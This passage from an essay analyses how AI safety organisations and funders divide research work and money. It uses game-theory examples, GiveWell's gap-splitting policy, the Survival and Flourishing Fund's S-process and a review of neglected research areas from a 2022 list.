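Competing organisations can also write a research agenda together. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) followed a conference in Singapore in April 2025 and sets out the topics that more than 100 contributors from 11 countries thought worth studying. Contributors included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A committee drafted it from the International AI Safety Report and earlier lists of research topics, including those of Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and revised it after several rounds of comments.

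The document highlights "areas of mutual interest", where competitors would gain by sharing their results. Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards. Song and colleagues think AI developers could do the same with risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which a developer has to take a specific action. But a company would benefit from good thresholds even if a rival did all the work of setting them, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, even if they all agree that it is valuable.

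The Singapore Consensus was meant to identify priorities, and none of its stated goals involves assigning the work. The contributors took part as individuals, so they could not commit their employers to anything. Song and colleagues also tried to include topics suggested by researchers in every sector, so a topic's presence is only weak evidence that it is urgent.

It covers the director's own subject, calling for ways to infer with few resources that a model has rare or suppressed abilities. She would learn that a wide range of researchers think sandbagging is worth studying, but not whether any of them plans to study it next year. Song and colleagues add that methods for drawing out dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. Several companies might therefore develop the same method in private, even if they fully agree on the priorities.

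*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, has a section that arranges priorities by policy area. This may help a ministry find the topics that concern it, but when several ministries and institutes share a policy area, each may leave the work to the others.

80,000 Hours describes what a fuller agreement would require. A group would list its best opportunities, work out how many people each should have, and then ask each member to make whatever move brings the group closer to that allocation. The Singapore Consensus supplies a list. For the allocation, 80,000 Hours gives a rough example for a community choosing among the world's problems:

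- 40 per cent of people in the most effective area
- 23 per cent in the next one or two
- 12 per cent on research into priorities
- 15 per cent spread over neglected areas that might later become the most important
- 10 per cent in areas with a high probability of success

It warns that any of these figures could easily change by ten points or more. If AI safety organisations agreed on such a split, a director could compare it with the actual shares, such as interpretability's 35 per cent of the papers in *Whose Safety?*, and choose the area furthest below its target. But they would first have to agree on which area is the most effective, which is much harder for rivals than agreeing that thirteen subjects all matter.

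### Setting a date to reconsider

Even a good division of work goes out of date, so a director can decide in advance when to check whether other organisations have entered her area. This rule is harder to find in organisations' own documents than the others. Neither the Cooperative AI Foundation's criteria nor AE Studio's 2023 agenda sets a date for such a check. AE Studio did increase its direct work on alignment when it came to expect advanced AI sooner. It had originally planned to use its profits to develop brain-computer interfaces, partly so that people with enhanced abilities could solve alignment.

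Timing matters because leaving late saves little. Suppose the director's sandbagging test takes a year and is worth 10 points if her team finishes first, but only 2 if a company does, since it would then serve just as a check. Her team could do other work worth 0.8 points a month. If she learns that the company has a 70 per cent chance of finishing first, carrying on is worth

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points.

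If she learns this after three months, she should leave, because her remaining nine months would be worth 7.2 points elsewhere. After six months, the remaining time would be worth 4.8 points elsewhere, and leaving is only slightly better than staying. After nine months, it would be worth 2.4, so she should finish the test even though the company will probably be first. An annual review would come too late to help with this project. At a very early review, the company may not yet have given any sign of its plans, so she might check after three months and again after five.

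The rule gives the wrong answer in areas where returns increase at first, because another team's arrival is then a reason to stay. It can also leave an area empty if two non-profits review their plans in the same week, see each other at work there, and both leave. They could avoid this by talking first.

### Work that others can build on

A team that leaves early wastes less work if others can use what it has finished. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds new test environments and measures of successful cooperation because they help build the field's infrastructure. Anthropic proposes a shared tool for studying faulty supervision. A team would add deliberate errors to a correct scoring system, make sure that a model understood the errors, and train the model on the faulty scores. Other researchers could use this set-up to test whether their methods still led the model to do the task properly.

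80,000 Hours points out that making 1,000 people 1 per cent more effective is worth as much as adding 10 people. AI safety has at least 1,100 full-time staff, so if the director's ten researchers spent a year on a tool that made everyone in the field 1 per cent more productive for a year, the field would gain roughly as much work as they put in. But most tools serve a single area. In an area with 20 people, the tool would have to make everyone 50 per cent more productive for a year, or 10 per cent for five years, to produce the same gain.

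Five years is a long time for an AI test to stay useful. Anthropic notes that many tests of ability, including hard ones, soon become so easy for new models that the results reveal little about progress. A director who wants to build infrastructure should therefore find out who would use it and for how long, preferably before writing any code. She should also consider harmful uses. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that the ability to understand other agents can help an AI system deceive and manipulate them as well as cooperate with them, so a test that developers use to improve this ability could do harm. The foundation prefers research that advances cooperation more than it advances deception and manipulation.

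### Bringing in new researchers

Shared tools also make it easier for newcomers to start. Suppose the director persuades a researcher to leave a control team, where he produces 1 unit of work a year, and join her multi-agent project, where he produces 1.2. AI safety gains only 0.2 units a year. Suppose she instead hires someone from outside the field who produces 0.5 units in the first year. If training the newcomer takes up a fifth of the time of a colleague who produces 1 unit a year, AI safety loses 0.2 units of the colleague's work and still gains 0.3 overall.

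The Cooperative AI Foundation follows this rule by funding PhD students and running a separate grant track for people early in their careers. In that track, it also considers how much a grant would advance a promising researcher's career. AE Studio aims to recruit from neglected disciplines such as neuroscience. It says in *AE and AI Alignment* that it wants to bring in more experts and reduce the field's shortage of talent.

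New researchers are a poor choice when the work is urgent or when nobody has time to train them. AE Studio expects most people to struggle to produce useful alignment research at first. Its solution is to pair experienced software engineers with alignment researchers who have more good ideas than time, so that the engineers can contribute before they become experts. 80,000 Hours thinks people joining the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, can easily take several years to become trusted and fully up to speed. If the newcomer in the example produced only 0.1 units in the first year, the training time would make that year a net loss.

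Some apparent newcomers would have joined the field anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports early-career researchers through the MATS training fellowship, whose fellows have already chosen to work on AI safety. Many would otherwise have gone into interpretability or control, so steering them towards cooperation takes researchers from those areas, as hiring from another team would. The loss is smaller than with an established researcher, because a fellow has not yet spent years training in another specialty.

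## How can funders avoid paying twice or waiting for one another?

The director needs money to hire anyone, and the foundations she asks react to one another's grants. Suppose her sandbagging project needs $100,000 and foundation B would pay all of it. If foundation A gives $60,000 first, B pays the remaining $40,000 and spends the $60,000 saved on its next choice, perhaps a course for journalists. The project receives $100,000 either way, so the only effect of A's grant for sandbagging research is to fund the course.

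### The arithmetic of displacement

Suppose every $1,000 spent on the project does 1 point of good. By A's standards, $1,000 does 0.7 points if spent on A's next choice and 0.5 if spent on B's. A's $60,000 therefore did 30 points of good, because it freed B's money for B's next choice. It would have done 42 if A had left the project to B and funded its own next choice.

B may not withdraw the full amount. If it withdraws a share d of whatever A gives, each $1,000 from A does

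(1 − d) × v + d × w

points of good, where v is the value of $1,000 to the project and w its value to B's next choice. With v at 1 and w at 0.5, A should prefer the project to its own next choice as long as d is below 60 per cent. This assumes that the project can use extra money as well as it used the first $100,000.

Displacing another funder's money does little harm when both funders agree on where it should go next. In *Stop asking how good is this to decide between donation*, a donation adviser tells donors not to wait for the opportunities his team finds most exciting, because "it all funges". Donors who trust the team's whole list can give to anything on it, since other donors' money will move to the rest. They have more reason to worry if they like only one item, because their gift may free other donors' money for items they don't value.

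### The giver's dilemma

When two funders would each rather the other paid for a project, both have a reason to wait. GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, named this problem in 2014 in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*. It imagined two donors who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If one learns that the other plans to give, they can spend their own money elsewhere, so neither wants to reveal their plans.

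In the sandbagging example, suppose A and B have $100,000 each, and the project achieves nothing unless it gets the full sum. The table shows how much good the two budgets do together, by A's standards.

| Who pays for the project | Project | A's next choice | B's next choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 100 | 70 | 0 | 170 |
| Half each | 100 | 35 | 25 | 160 |
| A alone | 100 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
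| Nobody | 0 | 70 | 50 | 120 |

If B's preferences mirror A's, each would most like the other to pay, but either would rather pay alone than see the project fail. It can fail anyway. Each foundation holds back, expecting the other to give way, until the director runs out of money. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes the same outcome, in which two donors each fund their second-favourite charity and the favourite they share gets nothing. (With more than two parties this resembles what economists call the volunteer's dilemma, which the next section takes up.)

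GiveWell prefers that Alice and Bob be honest with each other and each pay half. Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on the post, thought donors with similar values could do better by pooling what they know. If they also agreed on the best second choice, it would no longer matter who paid for what, and one of them could fund the charity alone to save paperwork.

A could also offer to pay $50,000 if B does the same. B would then be choosing between 160 points and 120, so it should accept. But B has to believe that A will pay nothing if B refuses. If B expects A to pay the full amount in the end, it will refuse and wait.

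### Splitting the gap

The best-documented attempts to solve this problem come from global health. In 2014 GiveWell was advising Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which expected to give GiveWell's recommended charities slightly more than all individual donors combined. Because most individuals give in December, Good Ventures could have waited until January and brought every charity to exactly the right total. But then any individual's gift would only have reduced the foundation's, so Good Ventures announced its grants before the individuals gave.

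A large donor privately told GiveWell that it planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million in total, while the donor wanted it to raise up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had used this information to steer other donors away, SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million, and the donor's $1 million would have added nothing to the total. If the donor had kept quiet until everyone else had given, SCI would have had $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between, at $6.8 million, so that the donor lost only half the benefit of its gift by sharing its plan.

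David Barry, another commenter, suggested a fair alternative to halfway, which was to weight the two outcomes by the money behind each. With about $3.3 million on GiveWell's side and $1 million on the donor's, the target would have been $6.53 million. His rule gives a large funder more influence over the target, so a small funder has less reason to share its plans.

By the next year, according to GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), the charities could use far more money. GiveWell considered three policies for the foundation, Good Ventures. It could fill whatever gap individual donors left, which would fully fund every charity but give individuals a reason to stop donating. It could match each individual gift, which would encourage donors but let them decide where the foundation's money went. Or it could pay a fixed share of the gap, whatever others did.

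GiveWell chose the fixed share, except that it wanted Good Ventures to fill the most valuable gaps completely. Those gaps came to $24.9 million. Good Ventures was to give either that sum or half the total of all the gaps worth filling, whichever was larger. Half was larger, at about $44.4 million, and GiveWell assigned the money in order of priority. It settled on half largely because it did not want to base the share, or appear to base it, on a forecast of what individuals would give.

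In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016*, Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, said he had not come across splitting before but found it defensible. He compared it to a rule under which each of n people who cannot talk to one another does 1/n of a job. The job gets done if everyone follows the rule and knows what n is. If five funders each plan to pay a fifth and two drop out, the project gets 60 per cent of its budget, which may be too little to start.

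Ali also considered a mixture. The foundation would pay half the gap at once, wait for individuals, and then pay half of what was still missing. For a gap of 100 to which individuals give x, the charity would receive

50 + x + (50 − x)/2 = 75 + x/2.

It would always get at least 75, but each extra dollar from an individual would add only 50 cents.

Even when a foundation simply splits a charity's funding gap with other donors, their gifts can reduce what it pays later if the gap lasts more than a year, according to *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016). Suppose a charity lacks 100, the foundation pays 50, and nobody else gives. Next year the foundation will pay 25 of the remaining 50. If an individual gives 10 this year, only 40 remains, so the foundation pays 20 next year, a reduction equal to half the gift. If it kept halving the gap every year, its total giving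 would eventually fall by nearly the full 10, and the individual would only have helped the charity get its money sooner. GiveWell had accepted in 2014 that some cancelling out over several years was inevitable, but thought the effect too rough and indirect to matter much.

Another critique, *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, argues that Good Ventures' fair share was probably over 80 per cent, given how much richer it was than other donors. It also questions why the foundation should guard against donors who had not yet tried to exploit it. The foundation's side replied, in a passage quoted in *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, that filling the gaps would have made the foundation's own dollars do slightly more good but pushed other donors' dollars into worse uses. The foundation guessed that the loss was larger than the gain. Whether it was right depends on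 how many donors would have left and what they would have funded instead.

The arrangement was short-lived. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, still favoured splitting as the default where funders cannot negotiate, but he no longer used it to set the total for GiveWell's charities, which he put at $50 million on other grounds. He also thought he had spent too much of the year on coordination and too little on what the foundation's last dollar would achieve if saved. A funder with a poor estimate of the value of its own next choice cannot tell how much it loses through displacement.

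### Share limits and matching

Some funders limit their share of a grantee's budget instead of their share of a funding gap. With a limit of s, a funder can give at most s/(1 − s) dollars for each dollar from elsewhere. At 50 per cent that is one dollar, and at 80 per cent it is four. If the director has raised $30,000 from others, a foundation with a 50 per cent limit can give her no more than $30,000, however good the project is. Like a matching offer, the limit encourages other funders to give. It also protects the director from losing all her funding if one funder leaves.

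Share limits are hardest on neglected areas. If a funder will cover at most half of a team's total budget, it can give nothing to a team that has raised no money elsewhere. To be the first to fund such an area, it would have to waive the limit for the first year or two, or count unpaid work and free computing as contributions from others.

At least one AI safety fund now commonly uses explicit matching. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. About $9.7 million of this would go to organisations only if other donors gave too. The fund wanted to encourage other donors and make its grantees more independent. Tallinn matched each outside dollar at rates such as $0.50, $1 or $3. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, could get up to $1.6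 million, but $1.39 million depended on outside gifts.

A matching pledge raises total funding for AI safety only if the outside donors would otherwise have spent their money on something less useful. If they would have given to another safety group, that group loses the donation. And if the organisation can't find outside donors, the pledged money stays unspent, however good the organisation's work is.

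### Pooled funds and shared applications

Funders can also pool their money and let one panel allocate it, as the Alignment Project does for alignment research (a later section describes it). Members of a pool cannot accidentally pay for the same project twice or wait for one another to fund it, but they can still wait for one another to contribute to the pool. If B contributes $60,000 less because A contributes $60,000 more, A has displaced B's money just as it did with the sandbagging project. Members therefore need to fix their contributions before they know who else will join. Pooling also reduces variety, because applicants whom the panel rejects cannot apply to a second one.

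Funders give up less of their independence with a shared application. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has one rolling application form for all three tracks of its main round, and it may pass applications to other funders who might be interested. The director writes one proposal instead of four, and each funder can find out who else is considering it. This helps funders who want to divide the cost, but it also lets a funder see when it could safely wait.

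### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has gone further and automated part of the negotiation. *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* credits the design to Tallinn, Oliver Habryka and Andrew Critch, who scored areas for neglect in 2020. The "S" stands for simulation. The funders choose a group of recommenders, who read the applications and draw a curve for each applicant showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. In its basic form, a curve cannot rise and has three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money becomes worthless, and how the line bends between them. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders to show how much money they would trust each one with.

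The algorithm then hands out the money in small sums, such as $1,000. On each turn, it gives one recommender's sum to the applicant that recommender values most at the margin, given the total that applicant has received so far. It then updates every recommender's position on their curve for that applicant, and the next recommender takes a turn.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $30,000 each and allocate it $10,000 at a time to projects P and Q. Ana values the first $10,000 at 10 points for P and 4 for Q. Ben values it at 9 for P and 6.5 for Q. Each further $10,000 to the same project is worth one point less.

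| Turn | Recommender | Next $10,000 to P | Next $10,000 to Q | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 10 | 4 | P |
| 2 | Ben | 8 | 6.5 | P |
| 3 | Ana | 8 | 4 | P |
| 4 | Ben | 6 | 6.5 | Q |
| 5 | Ana | 7 | 3 | P |
| 6 | Ben | 5 | 5.5 | Q |

P ends with $40,000 and Q with $20,000. If Ana and Ben had each spent their money without seeing the other's choices, both would have put everything into P, leaving Q with nothing. The algorithm moved some of Ben's money from P to Q, which he prefers once P has enough funding.

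Ben would gain nothing here by pretending to dislike P. But if Ana had $60,000, she would go on funding P after Ben's turns ran out. He could then leave P to her, put all his money into Q, and get 55.5 points by his own values instead of 54. The S-process therefore weakens the incentive to wait but does not remove it. It relies partly on recommenders discussing their curves openly and on funders choosing people who will be honest.

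At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a project funded. In 2025, twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, and the Freedom Track accounted for $1,002,000 of the $1,014,000 recommended for PIBBSS, which supports research on intelligent behaviour. This suits neglected areas, because a proposal does not have to win over a majority that has never thought about the problem. But a project that most recommenders consider harmful can also get money unless they persuade its supporter or the funder steps in. The fund added a simulated recommender that averages all the recommenders' curves, which helps projects that many people like moderately. The research group FAR AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 through this simulated recommender.

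The fund can also pay early without paying twice. A round takes six to eight months, so trusted individuals can approve smaller advance grants, which usually arrive within a month. The fund later counts these towards the final award. Of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, organisations had already received $6.15 million this way. Another $0.59 million had gone to groups whose advances were larger than their final awards.

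The results depend on the curves, which people find hard to draw. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes an experienced recommender whose curves initially implied that no applicant could make use of more than $1.7 million. The recommender changed some of them after a colleague disagreed. The same piece also criticises having every recommender assess every application, apart from those they already know they won't support, because the recommenders duplicate one another's reading.

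Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate how much they can spend. If the value of the next dollar falls in a straight line from 10 at the start to zero at $200,000, it reaches 5 at $100,000. An algorithm that stops funding projects at 5 would give the applicant $100,000. An applicant who persuades the recommender that money would be of some use up to $400,000 would get $200,000 for the same project.

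Other donors can use the curves too. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports the fund's simulation of how it would have allocated another $5 million or $15 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $220,000 of the $5 million and $1.21 million of the $15 million. A donor who funds these extra grants is less likely to replace Tallinn's money, because Tallinn's budget for the round ran out before it reached them. Tallinn might still give those organisations less the following year.

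### Sharing the credit

Funders also have to decide how much of a result to count as their own. Suppose a project is worth 12 points, needs $50,000 from each of two funders, and fails if either pulls out. By counterfactual reasoning, each funder can claim all 12 points. Their claims add up to 24, twice what the project achieved.

The Shapley value divides the result among the funders so that their shares add up to the total. Each funder's share is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. If both funders are necessary, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 12. Each is first in one of the two orders, so each gets 6. If either could have paid for the whole project alone, the first would add 12 and the second nothing, so each would again get 6. Counterfactual reasoning would give both of them zero in that case, because the other would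 have paid, and if both acted on that reasoning, neither would fund the project.

The choice of method can change a decision. Suppose each funder could do 8 points of good by spending its $50,000 elsewhere. If each expects the other to support the project, each sees its own grant as adding 12 points, which is more than 8, so both pay. Together they get 12 points, but they would have got 16 if both had spent the money elsewhere. They would have made the better choice by using the Shapley value, since 6 is less than 8. But if B has already paid and cannot get its money back, A should join, because its $50,000 would now add 12 points. If A used the Shapley value, which is still 6, it would wrongly spend its money elsewhere.

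Counterfactual reasoning suits a funder deciding on a grant when other funders' choices are settled or easy to predict. Shapley values are more useful for dividing a cost in advance, or for adding up several funders' achievements without double-counting.

Critics object that Shapley shares depend on which parties are counted. If the research team is also necessary and counts as a third party, each funder's share falls from 6 to 4, although nothing about the project has changed. Calculating the shares also requires estimating what every possible combination of parties would achieve, and ten funders can combine in 1,024 ways. Defenders of counterfactual reasoning add that two funders who talk to each other don't need Shapley values, because they can compare the 12 points from funding the project together with the 16 from spending their money elsewhere.

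### Coefficient Giving's calls for proposals

Coefficient Giving, then named Open Philanthropy, issued the most prominent call for technical safety proposals in February 2025. It listed 21 research areas and planned to spend about $40 million on them over five months. By comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole 2025 round gave $34.33 million to 89 organisations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about 86 per cent of that, or roughly $30 million, went to AI, including policy work as well as research. For 2026 the fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million across all its rounds.

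Recommenders in the S-process compare the applications that organisations send in, while Open Philanthropy's staff listed research areas first and then asked researchers for projects that fitted them. The list included control evaluations and tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour, so it covered the director's sandbagging project. It also included several areas of interpretability, which has more papers than any other safety area, so the foundation was evidently not looking mainly for areas where few people work.

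A published list helps other funders predict where money will go, but they can read too much into it. Forty million dollars over 21 areas averages $1.9 million each, but the foundation had not promised to divide it evenly. If the good applications all came in five areas, the other 16 would get almost nothing. A smaller foundation that avoided all 21 in its search for neglected areas would then have helped to leave those 16 underfunded.

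Karnofsky worried about this kind of deference in 2016. He thought that if the foundation became known for filling every gap it liked, other donors would avoid the causes it was interested in. His concern came from global health, and the evidence from AI safety is thin. The Survival and Flourishing Fund clearly does not avoid everything that Open Philanthropy, a larger funder, supports. In 2025 it recommended grants to GovAI, FAR AI and MATS, all of which Open Philanthropy had funded before. But outsiders cannot tell whether those grants would have been larger without Open Philanthropy's involvement.

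The largest funder may turn down a project partly for reasons other than its quality, so other funders could be wrong to assume that the project is weak. Karnofsky explained that some grants take a lot of staff time, for example because a university is slow with paperwork or because the grant might cause controversy, and that this could decide a borderline case. A smaller foundation should therefore ask the applicant why the largest funder refused her before treating the refusal as a judgement on her research.

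Sudden changes also do more harm when a funder is large. If one funder provides 80 per cent of an area's money and halves its grants, the others have to triple theirs to keep total funding the same. Karnofsky wanted the foundation to review its allocations about once a year and to reduce them slowly, on a schedule, so that grantees and other donors could plan. A year's notice that a large funder is leaving her area could help the director more than a slightly larger grant, because it would give her time to find another funder.

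## Why can important problems stay empty when everyone looks for gaps?

A problem can matter to every organisation in AI safety and still have nobody working on it, even if funders have money to spare and directors are looking for gaps. In the simplest case, every organisation sees the gap and leaves it for another to fill.

### Waiting for someone else

Suppose several non-profits want a public set of sandbagging tasks. Any one of them could build it, and all would benefit equally. Diekmann (1985) analysed this kind of situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of n candidates gets a benefit b if at least one of them acts. A candidate who acts gives up c, which is less than b, so each candidate is in the same position as a funder in the giver's dilemma.

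If the candidates cannot agree on who should act, each may act with some probability. Let q be the chance that any one candidate waits. A candidate that acts gets b − c for certain. A candidate that waits gets b unless the other n − 1 all wait too, so it can expect b(1 − q^(n−1)). In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

q^(n−1) = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that all n candidates wait is therefore

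q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

The table shows the results when acting costs a fifth of the benefit.

| Candidates | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% | 49% |

When candidates don't know one another's plans, having more of them makes it more likely that nobody acts. This uncertainty also makes duplication likely, because several candidates often act at once. Waiting brings no gain on average, since each candidate expects b − c (the benefit of the work minus the burden of doing it), which is what it would get by doing the work itself.

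In the model, one contribution is enough, all candidates have the same costs and benefits, and they decide at the same time without talking. One contribution may be enough for some tasks, but a hard problem may need several attempts. Research organisations also have different costs and can talk to one another. Diekmann found a definite answer to how a rational player should act only when players could communicate freely. A director who sees in March that nobody has started can still start in April, so waiting will often delay work rather than prevent it.

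For a research organisation, c is mainly the value of the other work it would give up. With 20 candidates, the chance that none acts is less than 1 per cent if c is 1 per cent of b, but 79 per cent if c is 80 per cent of b. So the model predicts empty areas mainly where entering would be only slightly better than what organisations are already doing. It cannot by itself explain why they would all ignore a problem they knew was far more valuable than their current work.

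According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the theory's prediction that individuals do less in larger groups, but usually not its prediction that the work is less likely to get done. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) let students pay to recover money that another player had stolen from their group. When everyone's costs were equal, each victim paid 47 per cent of the time in groups of two and 24 per cent in groups of five, but the chance that at least one paid did not fall significantly. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that cases with no volunteer became rarer as groups grew.

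One reason may be that some people want to be the one who acts. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (2017), Ted Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo told participants that one member of their group had missed out on a $10 bonus and that any other member could give up $1 or $4 to help. Between 15 and 36 per cent appeared to prefer helping to letting someone else help, depending on the cost and whether donors would be named. If 15 per cent of organisations felt the same way, a group of 20 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. Students giving away a few dollars are a weak guide to how organisations choose a year's work, but organisations also want credit, and more students appeared to prefer helping when donors would be named.

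In *On bystander effects regarding AI risk*, Schubert (2022) notes that people have used the bystander effect, the tendency to help less when others are present, to explain why so few resources go into reducing AI risk. A simpler explanation is that people overestimate how much others are doing. *PSA*, a June 2026 post, followed a conversation with someone who assumed that a large fraction of safety researchers were working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. The post's title put the number at "almost nobody", while one reader thought it was a few hundred.

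A director can also spot a real gap and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Lennart Heim, who studies the role of computing power in AI governance, has said he noticed that nobody seemed to be working on the subject. He first thought he must be wrong about its importance, because otherwise so many clever people would have taken it up.

### Problems without a name

A problem with no papers gets no category on a map of the field. Directors then choose the emptiest category on the map, so nobody takes up the missing problem, and it is left off next year's map too.

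A rated list of research areas can leave out problems that later attract more work. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a 2022 list by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and a co-author, rated 12 areas for importance, neglectedness and tractability. It did not rate control, which has since grown, or chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading an AI system's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The list mentions this idea only in passing, in a criticism of another area, but the public listing of safety work for 2025 has 17 papers on it. Hendrycks also mentioned proxy gaming, in which a system exploits flaws in the measure it is meant to improve, but did not rate it because it was "not clearly an area in its own right". By 2025, a category that included proxy gaming had 11 papers and an estimated 20 to 70 staff.

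The list covered only problems that machine-learning researchers could study by experiment without making AI much more capable, and it was not meant to be complete. Even so, a director who used it in 2022 to find the emptiest area could not have chosen control.

One way to find unnamed problems is to imagine a future situation and ask what people would lack. Scher (2023), in *Five neglected work areas that could reduce AI risk*, did this for a period of very rapid AI development. Journalists and think tanks would struggle to keep up with events. A public agency might have to approve or reject a company's plan for aligning a new system, and would need a procedure for hearing critics, handling conflicts of interest and settling disagreements. If AI systems did most alignment research, someone would have to judge its quality. A director can identify these problems before anyone has written a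 paper on them, but she then has to check whether they are real and whether anything can be done about them yet.

### Areas that need new skills

A director may see a gap but rule it out because nobody on her team could do the work. Suppose five directors each have ten machine-learning engineers. One area is empty and needs economists, while another has 20 people and needs engineers. All five choose the second because it is the least crowded area they can staff. It grows to 70 people while the first stays at zero. Economists then have little reason to prepare for the first area because it offers no jobs.

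Each director's choice is sensible, since her engineers would do economics badly, but the gap stays open because all five hired from the same discipline. In the 2022 list, Hendrycks noted that good work on moral decision-making, which means getting AI systems to understand and follow ethical principles, benefits from a course or two in ethics, which few machine-learning researchers have taken. He also reported a concern that people without this background might produce poor work that became influential anyway. Filling the gap with whoever is available could therefore do more harm than leaving it open.

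A lack of equipment can leave an important problem empty even inside a crowded area. In 2022, many researchers were studying how to make AI systems robust to attack, but academics rarely worked on the largest systems because they lacked the computing power. A director who counted only the researchers would have thought the whole area was well covered.

### The cost of going first

In areas that need shared tools, the first team has to do set-up work that later teams avoid. Suppose the director's team does 9 points of good a year in its present area. It could do 12 in a new area, but only after someone has spent a year building a test environment that everyone can then use.

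| Choice | Good done over three years | Good done over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the present area | 27 | 45 |
| Go first | 24 | 48 |
| Enter after another team's first year | 33 | 57 |

With a three-year grant, the director should stay in her current area, even if she is sure that nobody else will open the new one. Four teams in her position would all stay and do 108 points of good in total. If one had opened the new area and the other three had followed, they would have done 123.

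A longer grant, in this case five years, makes it better for a team to open the area than to stay where it is, but it is better still to wait for another team to open it. This is a volunteer's dilemma. Each team gains 12 points if the area is opened, but the team that opens it loses 9. With four candidate teams, the formula gives a 68 per cent chance that none of them opens the area.

The first team can also take the easiest results, which Hendrycks thought were abundant in work on power-averseness (getting AI systems to avoid gaining more power than they need). Other researchers may cite its tools for years. If those advantages were worth more than 9 points to the director, she would have no reason to wait.

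### Many readers of one list

Publishing a list of gaps can send too many organisations into the same one. Suppose five teams read a ranking of five gaps, and each enters the one at the top. Four gaps stay empty. If each team instead chose at random, the average number left empty would be

5 × (1 − 1/5)^5 = 1.6.

If the teams talked first, they could cover all five. So a ranking is worse than an unranked list when the gaps are about equally good and readers don't coordinate. Hendrycks avoided arguing that any one area mattered most because he wanted researchers to spread out.

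Paper counts don't show whether several teams entered an area because they had read the same list, so it is hard to know how often this happens in AI safety. A list may also be out of date before anyone acts on it. Scher listed educational material about AI risk among the five neglected areas, but noted that work on it seemed to have expanded a lot in the previous six months.

### What became of the 2022 list

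Hendrycks gave seven of the 12 areas the highest rating for neglectedness. The public listing for 2025 allows only a rough check of these ratings, because its categories do not match his, its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and AE Studio found invented titles in its own entry.

| Area | Work in 2022 | Closest work in the 2025 listing |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | A new area | 33 papers on deception, lie detection and hidden knowledge |
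| Cooperative AI | Few researchers | 24 papers, 20 to 25 staff |
| Moral decision-making | A handful of people | No category, but 24 papers on written rules and character training |
| Power-averseness | A handful of people | No category, but 10 theory papers on behaviour such as power-seeking |
| Automated moral philosophy | Nobody | No category |
| AI for cyberdefence | Some research | No category |
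| AI to help leaders forecast and decide | First tests under development | No category |

Honesty has clearly gained the most. Hendrycks expected this, because it was easy to interest machine-learning researchers in the idea. Cooperative AI has also grown, though it remains small. A reader of the 2022 list questioned whether it had ever been so neglected, since researchers wrote nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone. How neglected it was depends on how many of those papers help with safety.

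Moral decision-making has partly returned under other names. Companies now write detailed rules for their models and train them to have a particular character, but this is quite different from the 2022 proposal to teach models the main ethical theories and have them weigh one against another. Researchers also study power-seeking, though they mostly predict the behaviour rather than train systems to avoid it. The last two areas in the table are more about using AI to protect society than about the safety of AI itself, so a list of technical safety research could easily miss them. Security firms have commercial reasons to work on cyberdefence in any case.

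Hendrycks gave both cooperative AI and automated moral philosophy (building AI systems that can do original research in ethics) the highest rating for importance and the lowest for tractability, so those ratings can't explain why only cooperative AI grew. Cooperative AI had a dedicated charity, a team at Google DeepMind, and many researchers who already knew how to study systems that learn by interacting. Automated moral philosophy needed an unusual mix of skills and had no dedicated organisation. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered, but they are consistent with the idea that areas fill when someone takes responsibility for them.

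Power-averseness was rated more tractable than either of the other two areas but gained less than cooperative AI. The likely obstacle is that companies do not want it. A system that avoids gaining power may be less useful to its owner, especially in war, and Hendrycks listed this among the main objections.

### Are the remaining gaps just bad prospects?

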